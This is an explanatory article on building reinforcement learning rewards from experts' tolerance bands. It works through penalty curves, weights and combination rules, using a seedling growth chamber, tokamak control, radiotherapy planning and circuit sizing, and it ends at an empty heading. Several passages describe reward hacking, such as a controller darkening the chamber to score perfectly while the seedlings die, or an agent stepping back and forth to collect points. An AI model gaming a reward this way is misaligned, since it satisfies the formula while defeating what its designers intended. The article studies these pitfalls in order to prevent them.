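# Rewards built from experts' tolerance bands, and how they can differ from what designers want

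## What does it mean to turn an expert's tolerance into a reward?

Reinforcement learning methods train AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score, and gradually shifts towards whatever scores well. A designer has to write the formula for that score. For tasks in engineering, medicine or science, the designer often starts with a list of specifications and an expert's view of how much error on each is acceptable. Specifications are measurable requirements on the result, such as a temperature error or a power draw, and the range of acceptable values is the tolerance band. The designer turns each deviation into a penalty, multiplies each penalty by a weight, and combines the results into one number, which training then tries to maximize.

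In a well-known case from nuclear fusion, *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a controller for a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils hold a hot plasma in place. They thought it reasonable to aim for a plasma current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and a plasma shape within 2 centimetres. Physicists can work with those tolerances as stated, but a learning algorithm needs a score for every state the plasma might reach, including the many that miss both aims.

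### Policies, rewards and returns

A system in training proceeds step by step. At each step it gets some information about its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The rule by which it chooses its actions is its policy. The rewards of a whole run add up to the return, and training searches for the policy with the highest return on average. (Many algorithms also discount, counting a later reward for slightly less than an earlier one.)

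Adding up rewards over a run can favour behaviour the designer didn't want. Brad Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, use the example of an agent that has to cross a grid to a goal square. If the agent loses one point per step, the return is minus the number of steps, and the best policy takes the shortest route. A designer who wants the same behaviour might instead give one point for every move towards the goal and nothing for other moves. The return then counts moves towards the goal, so an agent can keep collecting points by stepping back and forth without ever arriving, for as long as the run lasts.

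In some design tasks, only one score counts, so the reward and the return are the same and there is nothing to sum. *TL-GRPO* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to size analog circuits, which means choosing the dimensions of transistors and other parts so that the circuit meets its targets. The model gets up to five simulator calls per problem, and only its best design counts.

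Li and colleagues' training method also shows why several goals usually have to be combined into one number. At each turn, the method samples eight alternative designs from the same starting point, scores each, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's spread. Training then makes the above-average designs more likely. This arithmetic needs a single score for each design. A design with better gain and worse power consumption can't be placed above or below average until somebody sets an exchange rate between the two specifications, meaning how much extra power consumption to accept for each unit of gain. Other methods keep the scores separate and produce a set of compromises, but a person still has to weigh the specifications later, when choosing among them.

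### A growth chamber for seedlings

Suppose a grower raises seedlings in a closed cabinet, where a controller sets the heater, humidifier and lamps. The grower cares about temperature, humidity and the electricity bill, and gives two numbers for each. The inner breakpoint, *a*, is the largest deviation with no penalty. The outer breakpoint, *b*, is the smallest deviation that counts as unacceptable. The designer adds a weight, *w*.

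| Specification | *a* | *b* | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature error (average distance from target over the day) | 0.5 °C | 2 °C | 5 |
| Humidity error (average distance from target over the day, in percentage points) | 5 points | 15 points | 2 |
| Energy use | 10 kWh a day | 20 kWh a day | 3 |

For energy the "deviation" is simply the day's consumption. The penalty on each specification is 0 up to *a*, rises in a straight line to 1 at *b*, and stays at 1 beyond. In symbols, for a deviation *x* between the breakpoints, the penalty is (*x* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*). The function that turns a deviation into a penalty is the penalty curve, and the flat stretch beyond *b* is its saturation. The reward for a day is minus the weighted sum of the three penalties:

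reward = −(5 × temperature penalty + 2 × humidity penalty + 3 × energy penalty)

Take a controller setting that leaves a temperature error of 1.1 °C and a humidity error of 8 points, and uses 14 kWh a day.

- Temperature: (1.1 − 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.4, and 5 × 0.4 = 2.0.
- Humidity: (8 − 5) / 10 = 0.3, and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.
- Energy: (14 − 10) / 10 = 0.4, and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

The weighted penalties add up to 3.8, so the day's reward is −3.8, on a scale from −10 (worst) to 0 (best). Every run lasts 20 days whatever happens to the plants, so a run made up of days like this one gives a return of −76.

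Runs have a fixed length so that a controller can't lose fewer points by killing the seedlings early. Knox points out that adding the same constant to every reward is harmless only when all runs from a given state have the same length. No day in the chamber scores above zero, so if a run ended when the seedlings died, a controller that killed them on the first day would lose at most 10 points, while one that kept them alive in the conditions above would lose 76.

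### Where the method comes from

The method is much older than its use in training AI. Goal programming, which minimises deviations from a list of targets, got its name from a 1961 book by Charnes and Cooper. According to MCDM Society's *Short MCDM History*, from an association for research on decisions with several criteria, its essence was already in an article they wrote with Ferguson in 1955. Harrington's desirability functions of 1965 scored each quality of a product from 0 to 1, and in 1980 Derringer and Suich gave them a form with explicit lower limits, upper limits and targets. NIST's *Multiple responses*, from the US standards institute, still presents this form with their example of a tyre tread whose hardness should lie between 60 and 75. In physical programming, from 1996, engineers sorted the values of each criterion into regions running from highly desirable to unacceptable.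 The idea reached reinforcement learning as reusable software when Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) included a tolerance function in *DeepMind Control Suite*, a collection of simulated movement tasks. The function returns 1 inside given bounds and can fall off smoothly over a chosen margin outside them. Degrave and colleagues applied the same pattern to real plasma in 2022, turning each error into a quality measure between 0 and 1 before combining them. In 2026 the idea reached the training of language models for circuit sizing, in work by Li and colleagues in January and by Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SLIC*, in November.

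### What can get lost on the way

The grower's intended objective is healthy seedlings at an affordable electricity bill, whether or not anyone writes it down. The table of breakpoints records the tolerances the grower stated. The formula is the stated reward, often called the proxy reward in research papers, and it is the only one of the three used in training. Parts of the objective can be lost when the grower turns it into tolerances, and more can be lost when the designer turns the tolerances into a formula.

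Shi and Knox (2026) write in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that aims such as minimising a passenger's discomfort typically can't be measured directly, so designers have to reward a measurable stand-in. In their driving example, peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stands in for collisions. But the peak can be high when there is no collision, as in an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian, and low when there is one, as when a car slowly scrapes along a row of parked cars.

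The chamber has the same problem. The grower's list omits light, probably because no grower would think of raising seedlings in the dark. A controller that switches off the lamps, holds temperature and humidity inside their bands and uses 6 kWh a day earns a reward of 0, the highest possible, and the seedlings die. Averaging the temperature error over a day also hides brief extremes. One hour at 12 °C above target and twenty-three hours exactly on target give an average error of 0.5 °C, which is right at the inner breakpoint and incurs no penalty.

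Leaving a property out of the reward can also help, because the optimiser is then free to set it. Degrave and colleagues hold that a well-designed reward specifies as little as possible, so that the algorithm has room to find its own solution. When their reward specified only the position and current of the plasma in a tokamak, the trained controller produced a less elongated plasma, which removed a vertical instability even though the reward did not require this.

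Even if the tolerances are exactly right, they do not specify the shape of the penalty between the breakpoints, the weights, or the rule for combining the penalties, all of which the formula requires. For example, one setting of the chamber has a temperature error of 2 °C, which the grower has said is unacceptable, with humidity and energy inside their bands. It scores −5. Another has a temperature error of 1.4 °C, a humidity error of 11 points and a consumption of 16 kWh. All three are mediocre, but none is unacceptable. Each incurs a penalty of 0.6, and the setting scores −6. Training on this reward therefore favours the setting that the grower ruled out over the one the grower would accept.

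Roboticists have met this problem in practice. *PolicyIK* (2026) concerns robot arms that must reach a position and an orientation with both errors inside their tolerances at the same time. A reward based on the sum of the errors doesn't enforce this requirement, because the robot can earn more reward by reducing whichever error is easier to reduce while the other stays outside its tolerance.

Xu and colleagues describe a starker case from circuit design. Their model has to meet targets for an amplifier's gain, bandwidth, power consumption and phase margin (a measure of stability). They warn that directly adding up such metrics can favour circuits that consume little power because they fail to amplify. An engineer who sets a power limit assumes that the circuit works, but the sum does not include that assumption. Xu and colleagues therefore add it explicitly, giving a design no credit for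 its power, bandwidth or phase margin unless its gain is positive.

Designers also depart from the expert's numbers on purpose, because a reward has to help the system learn as well as measure its performance. A follow-up to the fusion work, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), scales each error between a "good" and a "bad" reference value, which are similar to the inner and outer breakpoints. If both values are tight, an untrained controller has difficulty finding any region that earns an appreciable reward. If the "bad" value is loose, the controller finds a signal easily but has more trouble learning precision, since each improvement changes the reward less. Xu and colleagues tried a small change of this kind, training one model with a 5 per cent tolerance on the targets and another with none. When both were tested on unfamiliar circuit types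 with the 5 per cent tolerance, the model trained with the tolerance met all four targets within eight turns in 70.6 per cent of attempts, against 60.1 per cent for the other. It also did better when the test allowed no tolerance. So a breakpoint in a published reward may reflect what helped the system learn, and not necessarily what an expert would accept.

### Misspecification and hacking

Some differences between the stated reward and the intended objective are harmless. For example, doubling all three weights in the chamber's reward doubles every return but does not affect how the policies rank. Reward misspecification is any difference that changes which behaviour ranks higher.

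Knox also tests a reward by how it ranks outcomes. A perfectly aligned reward ranks them as the people concerned would. His example is a car that earns one point for each stretch of progress and loses one point for a crash. A drive that covers four stretches and then crashes scores 3, while staying parked scores 0. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, so the reward is misspecified, even if each term looks sensible.

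Raising the penalty for a crash corrects the order of those two outcomes but may still not be enough, because a policy produces outcomes with certain probabilities and training maximizes the average reward. Knox gives a successful trip 10 points, the parked car 0 and a crash −50, which is the right order. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time then averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points and beats staying parked, though few passengers would get into a car that crashes on one trip in ten.

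Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the stated reward while lowering the intended objective. Misspecification is a fault in the formula from the day the designer writes it, whereas hacking also needs a system that finds the fault and can act on it. Tassa and colleagues found it surprisingly easy to write tasks that a learner could solve by strategies quite different from those expected. They ran a variety of learning agents on every task in their collection and revised the designs until they were satisfied. In the growth chamber, the missing line about light may never do any harm if the lamps run on a separate timer, but if the controller can switch them off, keeping the chamber dark is among the highest-scoring policies available.

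## How does an acceptable error become a penalty curve?

The grower's two numbers for temperature, 0.5 °C and 2 °C, fix only two points on the penalty curve. The designer still has to decide which direction counts as worse, how the penalty rises between the two points, and what happens beyond the second. All of these decisions affect how the trained system behaves, so each amounts to a claim about what the grower prefers, even if nobody asked the grower.

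Many published rewards use scores instead of penalties, with scores running from 1 down to 0. The two carry the same information, because the penalty is 1 minus the score.

### Direction and breakpoints

It is fine for an amplifier to have more gain than required, or for a healthy organ to receive less radiation than its limit, but a chamber's temperature can be too low or too high. The chamber's reward is based on the distance from the target, so it penalizes a degree too cold as much as a degree too warm. If cold kills the seedlings while heat only makes them spindly, the designer needs a different curve on each side of the target.

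Derringer and Suich's desirability functions have room for this. In the form that NIST presents, a quality *y* has a target *T*, a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*:

- from *L* to *T*, score = ((*y* − *L*) / (*T* − *L*))ˢ
- from *T* to *U*, score = ((*U* − *y*) / (*U* − *T*))ᵗ
- outside the limits, score = 0

The two limits can lie at different distances from the target, and the exponents *s* and *t*, which bend the curve, can differ too. The score stays at 1 above *T* when more is better, and below *T* when less is better.

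For the hardness of the tyre tread, Derringer and Suich set the target at 67.5, the middle of the desired range, and let the score fall in a straight line to 0 at 60 and at 75. A tread with a hardness of 61 therefore scores only 0.13, even though it is inside the desired range. Li and colleagues' circuit-sizing reward instead gives a score of 1 to any value inside the range, and the score falls only outside it. An expert who says "between 60 and 75" could mean either, so the designer has to ask whether the ends of the range are the last good values, which makes them inner breakpoints, or the last bearable ones, which makes them outer breakpoints.

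Li and colleagues also have to set how far outside the range a value can go before it scores 0, and they use a fixed fraction of the target rather than an engineer's judgement. This is convenient when a program generates thousands of training problems with slightly different targets, but it makes the tolerance depend on the unit. A tenth of 20 °C is 2 °C, but the same target in Fahrenheit is 68 °F, and a tenth of that is 6.8 °F, or 3.8 °C. Circuit specifications have this problem because engineers state gain in decibels, a logarithmic unit. One sample problem asks for a gain above 79.14 decibels and a power consumption below 17.77 microwatts. With a tolerance of a tenth on both, the power could exceed its limit by 10 per cent before its score reached 0, while the amplification could drop to about 40 per cent of what the target requires.

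### The flat stretch

The chamber's penalty curve is flat up to the inner breakpoint. The designer is therefore claiming that the grower doesn't care whether the error is 0.1 °C or 0.5 °C, and the controller has no reason to use electricity to reduce it from one to the other.

A reward from cancer treatment shows how easily such a declaration can be wrong. In brachytherapy, clinicians place a radioactive source inside or next to a tumour, and the treatment plan sets how long it stays at each position. Moradi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Treatment Planning for Interstitial HDR Brachytherapy for Locally Advanced Cervical Cancer*, trained a system that adjusts the priorities of the plan, after which a conventional optimiser computes the times. Their reward scores the dose that reaches the tumour, the share of the tumour that gets far more than the prescribed dose, and the dose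 to the bladder, the rectum and three parts of the bowel. Each of these measures has a goal, a tolerance window, a weight and a direction. When lower is better, the formula is:

- up to the goal, score = *w*
- within the window, score = *w* × (goal + tolerance − value) / tolerance
- beyond the window, score = 0

This is the chamber's curve turned upside down, with the goal as the inner breakpoint and the goal plus the tolerance as the outer one. For organs, the goal is the patient's dose limit, which accounts for radiation from earlier treatment. The tolerance window therefore lies above the limit.

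On this curve alone, a bladder that receives 99 per cent of its dose limit scores the same as one that receives 40 per cent. No radiotherapist would call those two plans equal, and Moradi and colleagues evidently agreed, because they added a bonus for organ doses well below the limit. The limit marked the most that clinicians would accept, but the bonus shows that they still preferred less. A designer can similarly ask the grower whether they would pay anything to reduce the error from 0.5 °C to 0.1 °C. If they would, 0.5 °C is not a true inner breakpoint.

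The bonus has a maximum, so it moves the flat stretch but doesn't remove it. The clinical plans of three test patients, in which every organ received less than 58 per cent of its limit, already have the full score of 100 per cent.

Moradi and colleagues trained the system on seven patients and tested it on nine others. Its plans scored 93.89 per cent on average, compared with 91.86 for the plans clinicians had actually made, but the system was trained to raise this score, while the clinicians were planning treatments. The system's plans scored higher for four patients and lower for five, though for three of those five the clinical plan was already at 100. The share of the tumour that received at least twice the prescribed dose improved, falling from 23.85 to 17.68 per cent on average. The dose to the rectum rose in all nine patients, from an average of about 68 per cent of its limit to 84.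 Because it never exceeded the limit, the basic curve gave no penalty for the increase, and only the bonus could register it. For one patient, the clinical plan already put the small bowel over its limit, at 113 per cent, and the system's plan raised this to 120 per cent while the overall score rose from 78.31 to 81.37. These results don't show whether physicians would prefer the new plans, and Moradi and colleagues list scoring by physicians as future work.

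### Between the breakpoints

A linear penalty increases at a constant rate. In the chamber, every extra 0.1 °C of error between 0.5 and 2 °C subtracts a third of a point, whether the temperature is slightly off target or close to ruining the seedlings.

People often become more concerned about each additional unit of error as the error grows, and a penalty curve that steepens reflects this. Radiotherapy software commonly uses such a curve. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *An integrated solution of deep reinforcement learning for automatic IMRT treatment planning*, describe the penalty that a commercial planning program minimises for external beams. It is half the weight times the square of the difference between the actual and desired dose, and it applies only when the plan misses the objective. Doubling the difference quadruples the penalty, so the program prioritises the largest violations.

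Li and colleagues' curves bend the other way, falling fastest just past the target and flattening toward the outer breakpoint, where the score reaches zero. If *u* is the fraction of the distance from the target to that breakpoint, a value below a required minimum scores (1 − *u*)², and a value above a permitted maximum scores (1 − *u*)³. Halfway out, the scores are 0.25 and 0.125, so three quarters or seven eighths of the penalty has already been applied. Li and colleagues say they want the model to meet its targets robustly and not to miss them marginally, which is a sensible preference for a circuit that a customer will reject for any miss. However, it also means that the score changes very little when a bad design gets worse.

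Mathematically, these are Derringer and Suich's curves with exponents of 2 and 3. *The desirability Package* (Kuhn, 2016), a guide to software for such functions, also plots exponents of 5 and 0.2. Halfway between the breakpoints, an exponent of 5 gives a score of 0.03 and an exponent of 0.2 gives 0.87, so the choice of exponent can make the same result close to worthless or close to perfect. Kuhn recommends using the exponent when one quality matters more than the others. The exponent then acts as a weight, and a reader of the finished formula can't tell whether a high exponent means that the quality is important or that small misses are serious.

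The "good" and "bad" reference values of tokamak control belong to yet another curve. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), who trained a controller for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, give the formula in a form that simplifies to

score = 2 / (1 + 19ˣ), where *x* = (error − good) / (bad − good)

and the score stays at 1 for any error smaller than "good". The number 19 is there to make the score exactly 0.1 at "bad". Subbotin and colleagues set "good" at 0 centimetres and "bad" at 8, so an error of 4 centimetres scores 0.37. As with Li and colleagues' curves, the steepest part comes right after the inner breakpoint.

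*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* uses default values of 0.005 and 0.05 for plasma shape, which are half a centimetre and 5 centimetres if the unit is the metre. Neither is the 2 centimetres that Degrave and colleagues aimed for, and a plasma exactly that far off would score about 0.55.

The table shows how much the curve's shape matters when everyone agrees on the breakpoints. It gives the temperature penalty in the growth chamber on three curves, all with the grower's breakpoints of 0.5 and 2 °C. The first is the straight line used so far. The second is the square of *u*, which keeps growing beyond the outer breakpoint. The third is Li and colleagues' cubic curve, expressed as a penalty.

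| Temperature error | Straight line | Square | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 °C | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 1.1 °C | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| 1.4 °C | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| 1.7 °C | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 2.0 °C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3.5 °C | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

An error of 1.1 °C gives a penalty of 0.40, 0.16 or 0.78, which becomes 2.0, 0.8 or 3.9 points when multiplied by the weight of 5. The grower's answers are the same in all three cases.

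The curve's shape changes which errors the controller corrects. Suppose it can reduce the temperature error by 0.3 °C by using 3 kWh more a day, which adds 0.9 penalty points while energy use is between its own breakpoints. On the straight line, the reduction always removes 1.0 point, so the controller makes it. On the square curve, going from 1.1 to 0.8 °C removes only 0.6 points, so the controller leaves the error alone, but going from 1.7 to 1.4 °C removes 1.4 points, so it makes the correction. On the cubic curve, the controller corrects the small error, which removes 1.5 points, but not the large one, which removes only 0.3, so a grower who sees a cold chamber stay cold might suspect a broken heater.

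The curve's shape also determines how variation affects the reward. Suppose one pair of days has errors of 1.1 °C on both days, and another has 0.5 °C on the first and 1.7 °C on the second. The straight line gives both pairs a total penalty of 0.8. The square curve penalises the steady pair less, at 0.32 against 0.64. The cubic curve penalises the uneven pair less, at 0.99 against 1.57, because moving from 1.1 to 1.7 °C adds less penalty than moving from 1.1 to 0.5 °C removes. The tokamak curve can also favour uneven results. With Subbotin and colleagues' settings, a plasma that is always 4 centimetres off scores 0.37 per step, while one that spends half its time exactly on target and half 8 centimetres off averages 0.55. A real plasma may not be able to behave like that.

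### Beyond the outer breakpoint

From 2 °C upwards, the chamber's curve is flat again, so all larger errors get the same penalty. Sometimes this is reasonable, because a circuit with a tenth of the required gain is as useless as one with a twentieth. But for seedlings, an average error of 3 °C may stunt them and one of 12 °C may kill them, and a controller that can't get the error back below 2 °C gets no extra penalty for letting the temperature drift further.

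Wang and colleagues' plan score has no such ceiling on the penalty for underdosing a tumour. They prescribe 50 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) for lung tumours and score the dose that at least 95 per cent of the target volume receives. A plan that reaches 50 gray gets 100 points. Below that, the score is 100 × (dose − 48.5) / 1.5, which gives 0 at 48.5 gray, −100 at 47 gray and −200 at 45.5 gray. The curve has an inner breakpoint but no outer one, so each further gray of underdose lowers the score by about 67 points, however bad the plan already is.

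Wang and colleagues' scores for organs also keep rising as the dose falls, even when it is already low. For the spinal cord, the score is 50 × (15 − maximum dose) / 15, so reducing the maximum dose by one gray adds the same number of points at 2 gray as at 14. This linear score expresses the preference for lower doses without the bonus that Moradi and colleagues needed to express part of it.

The system that Wang and colleagues trained doesn't receive these scores directly. It gets 20 points when an adjustment raises the plan's score, loses 20 when the score falls, and gets 5 when nothing changes. The curves determine whether a change is an improvement, but a large improvement earns the same reward as a tiny one. A separate rule takes away 200 points whenever the tumour dose drops below 95 per cent of the prescription. This rule creates a cliff, a point where a tiny change in the result produces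 a large change in the reward. A cliff suits limits where people treat results on either side differently.

A reward can also be a sharp cutoff with no gradual penalty. In one of Tassa and colleagues' tasks, a system has to swing up a pendulum and balance it, and the reward is 1 when the pole is within 30 degrees of vertical and 0 otherwise. A pole at 29 degrees gets the full reward, but at 31 degrees it gets no more than if it were hanging straight down.

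Their tolerance function lets the designer choose between a cliff and a slope. The designer sets the bounds, the margin, the score at the end of the margin and the type of curve. A margin of zero produces a cliff. With a positive margin, some curves reach 0 at its end and stay there, while others only approach 0, so a system far outside the bounds can still raise its score by coming closer. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*, from a robot simulator with a function of the same design, allows a score of exactly 0 at the margin only for the linear, cosine and quadratic types. The Gaussian type, a bell curve, never reaches 0. If the designer sets its score at the margin to 0.1, it passes through the same two points as the tokamak curve. Halfway between them, however, it gives a score of 0.56, compared with 0.37 on the tokamak curve, because a bell curve hardly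 falls at first and so penalizes small misses less.

The tokamak curve doesn't reach 0 either. With Subbotin and colleagues' settings, the score is 0.1 when the plasma is 8 centimetres from its target and about 0.006 at 16 centimetres. They add a sharp penalty beyond that point by ending the run. Unlike in the growth chamber, every step earns a positive score, so the controller loses whatever it could have earned in the rest of the run.

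A designer also has to decide how to score a missing measurement, for instance when a simulation crashes. Kuhn's software assigns it the average score over the possible range, which is 0.5 for a straight line. That may be harmless when a chemist ranks candidate molecules, but in a reward, a design that crashes the simulator would score higher than a working design whose measured value is near the outer breakpoint.

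### Permitted ranges for text

The same construction works on language. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeIF*, trained language models to follow countable instructions, such as a required number of words in each paragraph. A second model does the counting, with the help of small programs it writes for the purpose. Text inside the permitted range scores 1. Outside it,

score = exp(−3 × *d* / *m*)

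where *d* is the distance to the nearest end of the range and *m* is a measure of scale: the midpoint of the range, or the minimum if there is no maximum, and never less than 1. Suppose a paragraph should have 80 to 120 words. At 130 words it scores 0.74, and at 200 words 0.09. The score never reaches 0, so there is no outer breakpoint and a shorter overlong paragraph always beats a longer one. For a forbidden word, the range runs from 0 to 0 and *m* is 1, so a single use brings the score down to 0.05.

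The penalty does not depend on the width of the range. "Exactly 100 words" and "80 to 120 words" have the same midpoint, so ten words too many get the same penalty under both, although the person who wrote the first instruction presumably cares more about precision. The formula also penalizes going over a maximum more than falling short of a minimum of the same size, which no user asked for. Ten words too many score 0.55 under "at most 100 words", where the scale is the midpoint of 50, while ten words too few score 0.74 under "at least 100 words", where the scale is 100.

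Wen and colleagues saw a risk in rewarding near misses. Under a plain average, an answer that narrowly misses two instructions, scoring 0.9 on each, beats an answer that follows one perfectly and fails the other completely. A user who needs valid output may well want the second answer. Their final reward therefore gives a full point for each instruction followed, while all the failed instructions together add less than one point, set by their average score. The total is divided by the number of instructions, so the two near misses now earn 0.45 and the answer with one success earns at least 0.5. The graded curve still separates bad failures from slight ones, but the reward again drops sharply at the edge of the range.

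Wen and colleagues compared the versions on their own test set and three public benchmarks, which give credit only for full compliance. This is a more demanding comparison than one based on the training score. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 50.0 per cent after training with a pass-or-fail score for each instruction, 51.6 with a plain average of graded scores, and 52.8 with grading plus the cliff. A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 53.3, 53.5 and 55.2. Grading alone raised the larger model's average by only 0.2 percentage points, and restoring the cliff added another 1.7.

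## How are the penalties combined, and what do the weights mean?

The growth chamber's reward multiplies the three penalties by 5, 2 and 3 and adds them up. How much of one specification the controller will give up for another depends on both these weights and how wide the grower drew the bands, so the weights alone don't show how much each specification matters to the grower.

### The price of one unit

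Between the breakpoints, a straight-line penalty rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of *b* − *a*. One more unit of deviation therefore adds 1 / (*b* − *a*) to the penalty and takes *w* / (*b* − *a*) points off the reward. In the chamber, the prices are:

- Temperature: 5 / 1.5 = 3.33 points per °C
- Humidity: 2 / 10 = 0.2 points per percentage point
- Energy: 3 / 10 = 0.3 points per kWh

The penalty rises by 3.33 per degree of error and by 0.3 per kWh, so one degree counts as much as 3.33 / 0.3 = 11.1 kWh. The controller will therefore use up to about 5.5 kWh more a day to remove half a degree of error. This ratio holds only while both deviations lie between their breakpoints. Outside its breakpoints, a deviation's penalty stays constant, so once consumption has passed 20 kWh, using more electricity doesn't lower the reward further.

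Suppose the grower decides that 1 °C is already unacceptable, and the designer moves the outer temperature breakpoint from 2 °C to 1 °C. The penalty per degree becomes 5 / 0.5 = 10 points, equivalent to 33 kWh of electricity. The weights haven't changed, but the controller will now use three times as much electricity to correct the same error. Reducing an error from 1.4 to 1.1 °C, which used to earn a point, now earns nothing, so the controller will stop making that correction.

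The designer could restore the old rate of 11 kWh per °C by cutting the temperature weight to 1.67. But then the penalty for an unacceptable temperature would be only 1.67 points, while the penalty for unacceptable electricity use would still be 3. The designer can't keep both the old rate and the old penalty for failure, because a weight is the penalty for crossing the whole band. The original weights of 5 and 3 mean that going from 0.5 to 2 °C is five thirds as bad as going from 10 to 20 kWh, which a grower can agree or disagree with. Asking "how important is temperature compared with electricity?" is much less useful, because the answer has no definite meaning until the bands are fixed, and the designer has to ask again whenever a band moves.

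Designers who tune weights by hand often run into this problem. *Physical Programming for Multiobjective Optimization*, a chapter in an engineering textbook, asks how much a designer should raise a weight to make an objective more important, and whether 25 per cent is enough or 200 per cent is needed. In the chamber, adding 25 per cent to the temperature weight raises the exchange rate from 11.1 to 13.9 kWh per degree. If the heater can remove a degree of error with 10 kWh, the increase changes nothing, because the controller was already correcting the error. If it takes 12 kWh, the controller starts correcting an error it previously left alone. The effect of raising a weight therefore depends on what the equipment can do, which the designer may not know when choosing the weight.

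### Compensation

Because the penalties are added, a good result on one specification can make up for a bad result on another. Take two days with the temperature inside its band. On the first, humidity is 13 points off and the chamber uses 10 kWh, for a penalty of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. On the second, humidity is inside its band and the chamber uses 16 kWh, for a penalty of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The first day gets the higher reward because it uses 6 kWh less, even though its humidity is close to the point the grower called unacceptable.

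The grower might want that. Compensation is a problem only when the grower would refuse the trade, and the formula cannot represent a refusal.

The sum can also make compromises hard to reach. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) tested several combination rules on two criteria, each running from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The available designs formed a Pareto front, a set in which any design that is better on one criterion is worse on the other. On one front, a design with a value of *c* on the first criterion had 1 − 0.5*c* − 0.5*c*² on the second. The balanced design had about 0.56 on both criteria, while the two extreme designs had 0 on one and 1 on the other.

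With equal weights, the balanced design has a weighted sum of 0.56 and each extreme has 0.5, so minimizing the sum selects an extreme. Frommann tried 99 weights, from 0.01 to 0.99, and on this front the weighted sum only ever selected the ends. As the weight passes one half, the selected design jumps from one end to the other. On a front that curved the other way, the same formula selected designs in between. Adjusting the weights may therefore never produce a moderate design.

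### What the sum assumes about the grower

Adding penalties also assumes that how much someone cares about one specification doesn't depend on the others. In the chamber, each degree of temperature error adds a penalty of 3.33 points whether the air is dry or damp. But a grower who worries about mould might care much more about avoiding warmth on a damp day than on a dry one. No choice of weights or curves can represent this, because each curve takes only one deviation as its input.

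Vitoriano and Romero (1999), in *Extended interval goal programming*, call this assumption separability and argue that it can produce solutions heavily biased towards some of the goals. Their example has three goals, each scaled so that deviations are percentages. The first quantity should reach 100, with a penalty of 1 for each point below that and 2 for each point below 90. The second and third should stay at or below 110, with a penalty of 1 for each point above that and 2 for each point above 120. All three quantities depend on the same three decisions, so the goals can't all be met.

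Minimising the summed penalty gives a total of 23.58. The first goal ends up almost 16 points short and accounts for 21.71 of this total, while the second goal has a penalty of 1.86 and the third has none. Vitoriano and Romero then minimise the largest of the three penalties instead. This gives a penalty of 9.54 on each goal, which cuts the largest penalty by more than half but raises the total by about 5, to 28.63.

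They also offer a blend, which minimises

(1 − λ) × worst penalty + λ × total penalty

With λ = 1 this is the ordinary sum, and with λ = 0 only the worst penalty counts. As λ falls from 1 to 0, the example passes through four solutions:

| λ | Worst penalty | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| above about 0.8 | 21.71 | 23.58 |
| about 0.4 to 0.8 | 10.00 | 26.50 |
| about 0.14 to 0.4 | 9.86 | 26.71 |
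| below about 0.14 | 9.55 | 28.63 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first step, which cuts the worst penalty from 21.71 to 10 and adds about 3 points to the total. The last step adds almost 2 points to the total and lowers the worst penalty by only 0.3. A decision-maker who sees this table would probably choose one of the middle rows, but neither the pure sum nor the pure worst-case rule can produce those rows.

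The bias gets worse when penalties flatten out as deviations grow, as saturating curves do. Vitoriano and Romero reversed the slopes, so that the first 10 points of deviation added 2 each to the penalty and later points added 1. Minimizing the sum then put the whole penalty, about 26.9, on the first goal and none on the other two. Balancing the goals raised the total to 57.27, about 19 on each. Once one goal is past its first 10 points, each further point of deviation on it adds less to the total than a first point on another goal would. Minimizing a sum of flattening curves therefore tends to concentrate all the deviation on one specification.

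The blend guards against lopsided results in general, but it doesn't restore information about how the specifications interact, such as the fact that damp makes warmth worse. It can still help with the chamber's earlier problem, in which the plain sum ranked a day with an unacceptable 2 °C error (5 points of penalty) above a mediocre day (6 points). The largest single penalties on those days are 5 and 3, so the blend ranks the mediocre day higher for any λ below two thirds.

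### Multiplying scores

Derringer and Suich's desirability method multiplies scores instead of adding penalties. With scores *d* from 0 to 1, the weighted geometric mean is

*D* = (*d*₁^*w*₁ × *d*₂^*w*₂ × … × *d*ₙ^*w*ₙ)^(1 / total weight)

If any score is 0, the result is 0, so the outer breakpoint works as a veto. This fits the ordinary meaning of "unacceptable" better than a fixed number of penalty points does.

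The exchange rates also change with the state of the chamber. Under the geometric mean, a degree is worth 11.1 kWh multiplied by the energy score and divided by the temperature score. When the two scores are equal, the rate is the same as under the sum. At 1.7 °C and 12 kWh, where the temperature score is 0.2 and the energy score is 0.8, the rate rises to 44 kWh per degree. At 0.8 °C and 18 kWh, it falls to 2.8 kWh per degree. The controller therefore prioritizes whichever specification has the lower score.

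The worried grower wanted the trade-off between temperature and energy to depend on humidity. It still depends only on the temperature and energy scores, so the controller will use as much energy to correct a degree on a damp day as on a dry one. Frommann likewise classes the method as separable and contrasts it with fuzzy logic, in which the designer writes explicit rules, such as "if either criterion is undesirable, the result is undesirable". Such rules can express any interaction the designer thinks of, but the designer has to define degrees of undesirability, write the rules and decide how to convert their combined output into a number.

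The veto makes training harder. If humidity is beyond its outer breakpoint, the reward is 0 whatever happens to temperature and energy, and it stays at 0 even if humidity improves slightly. The reward therefore doesn't show a controller that starts there which way to go. Methods that compare a group of attempts have the same difficulty because, as Xu and colleagues point out, they can't learn anything from a group in which every attempt has the same reward.

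### Putting most of the weight on the worst score

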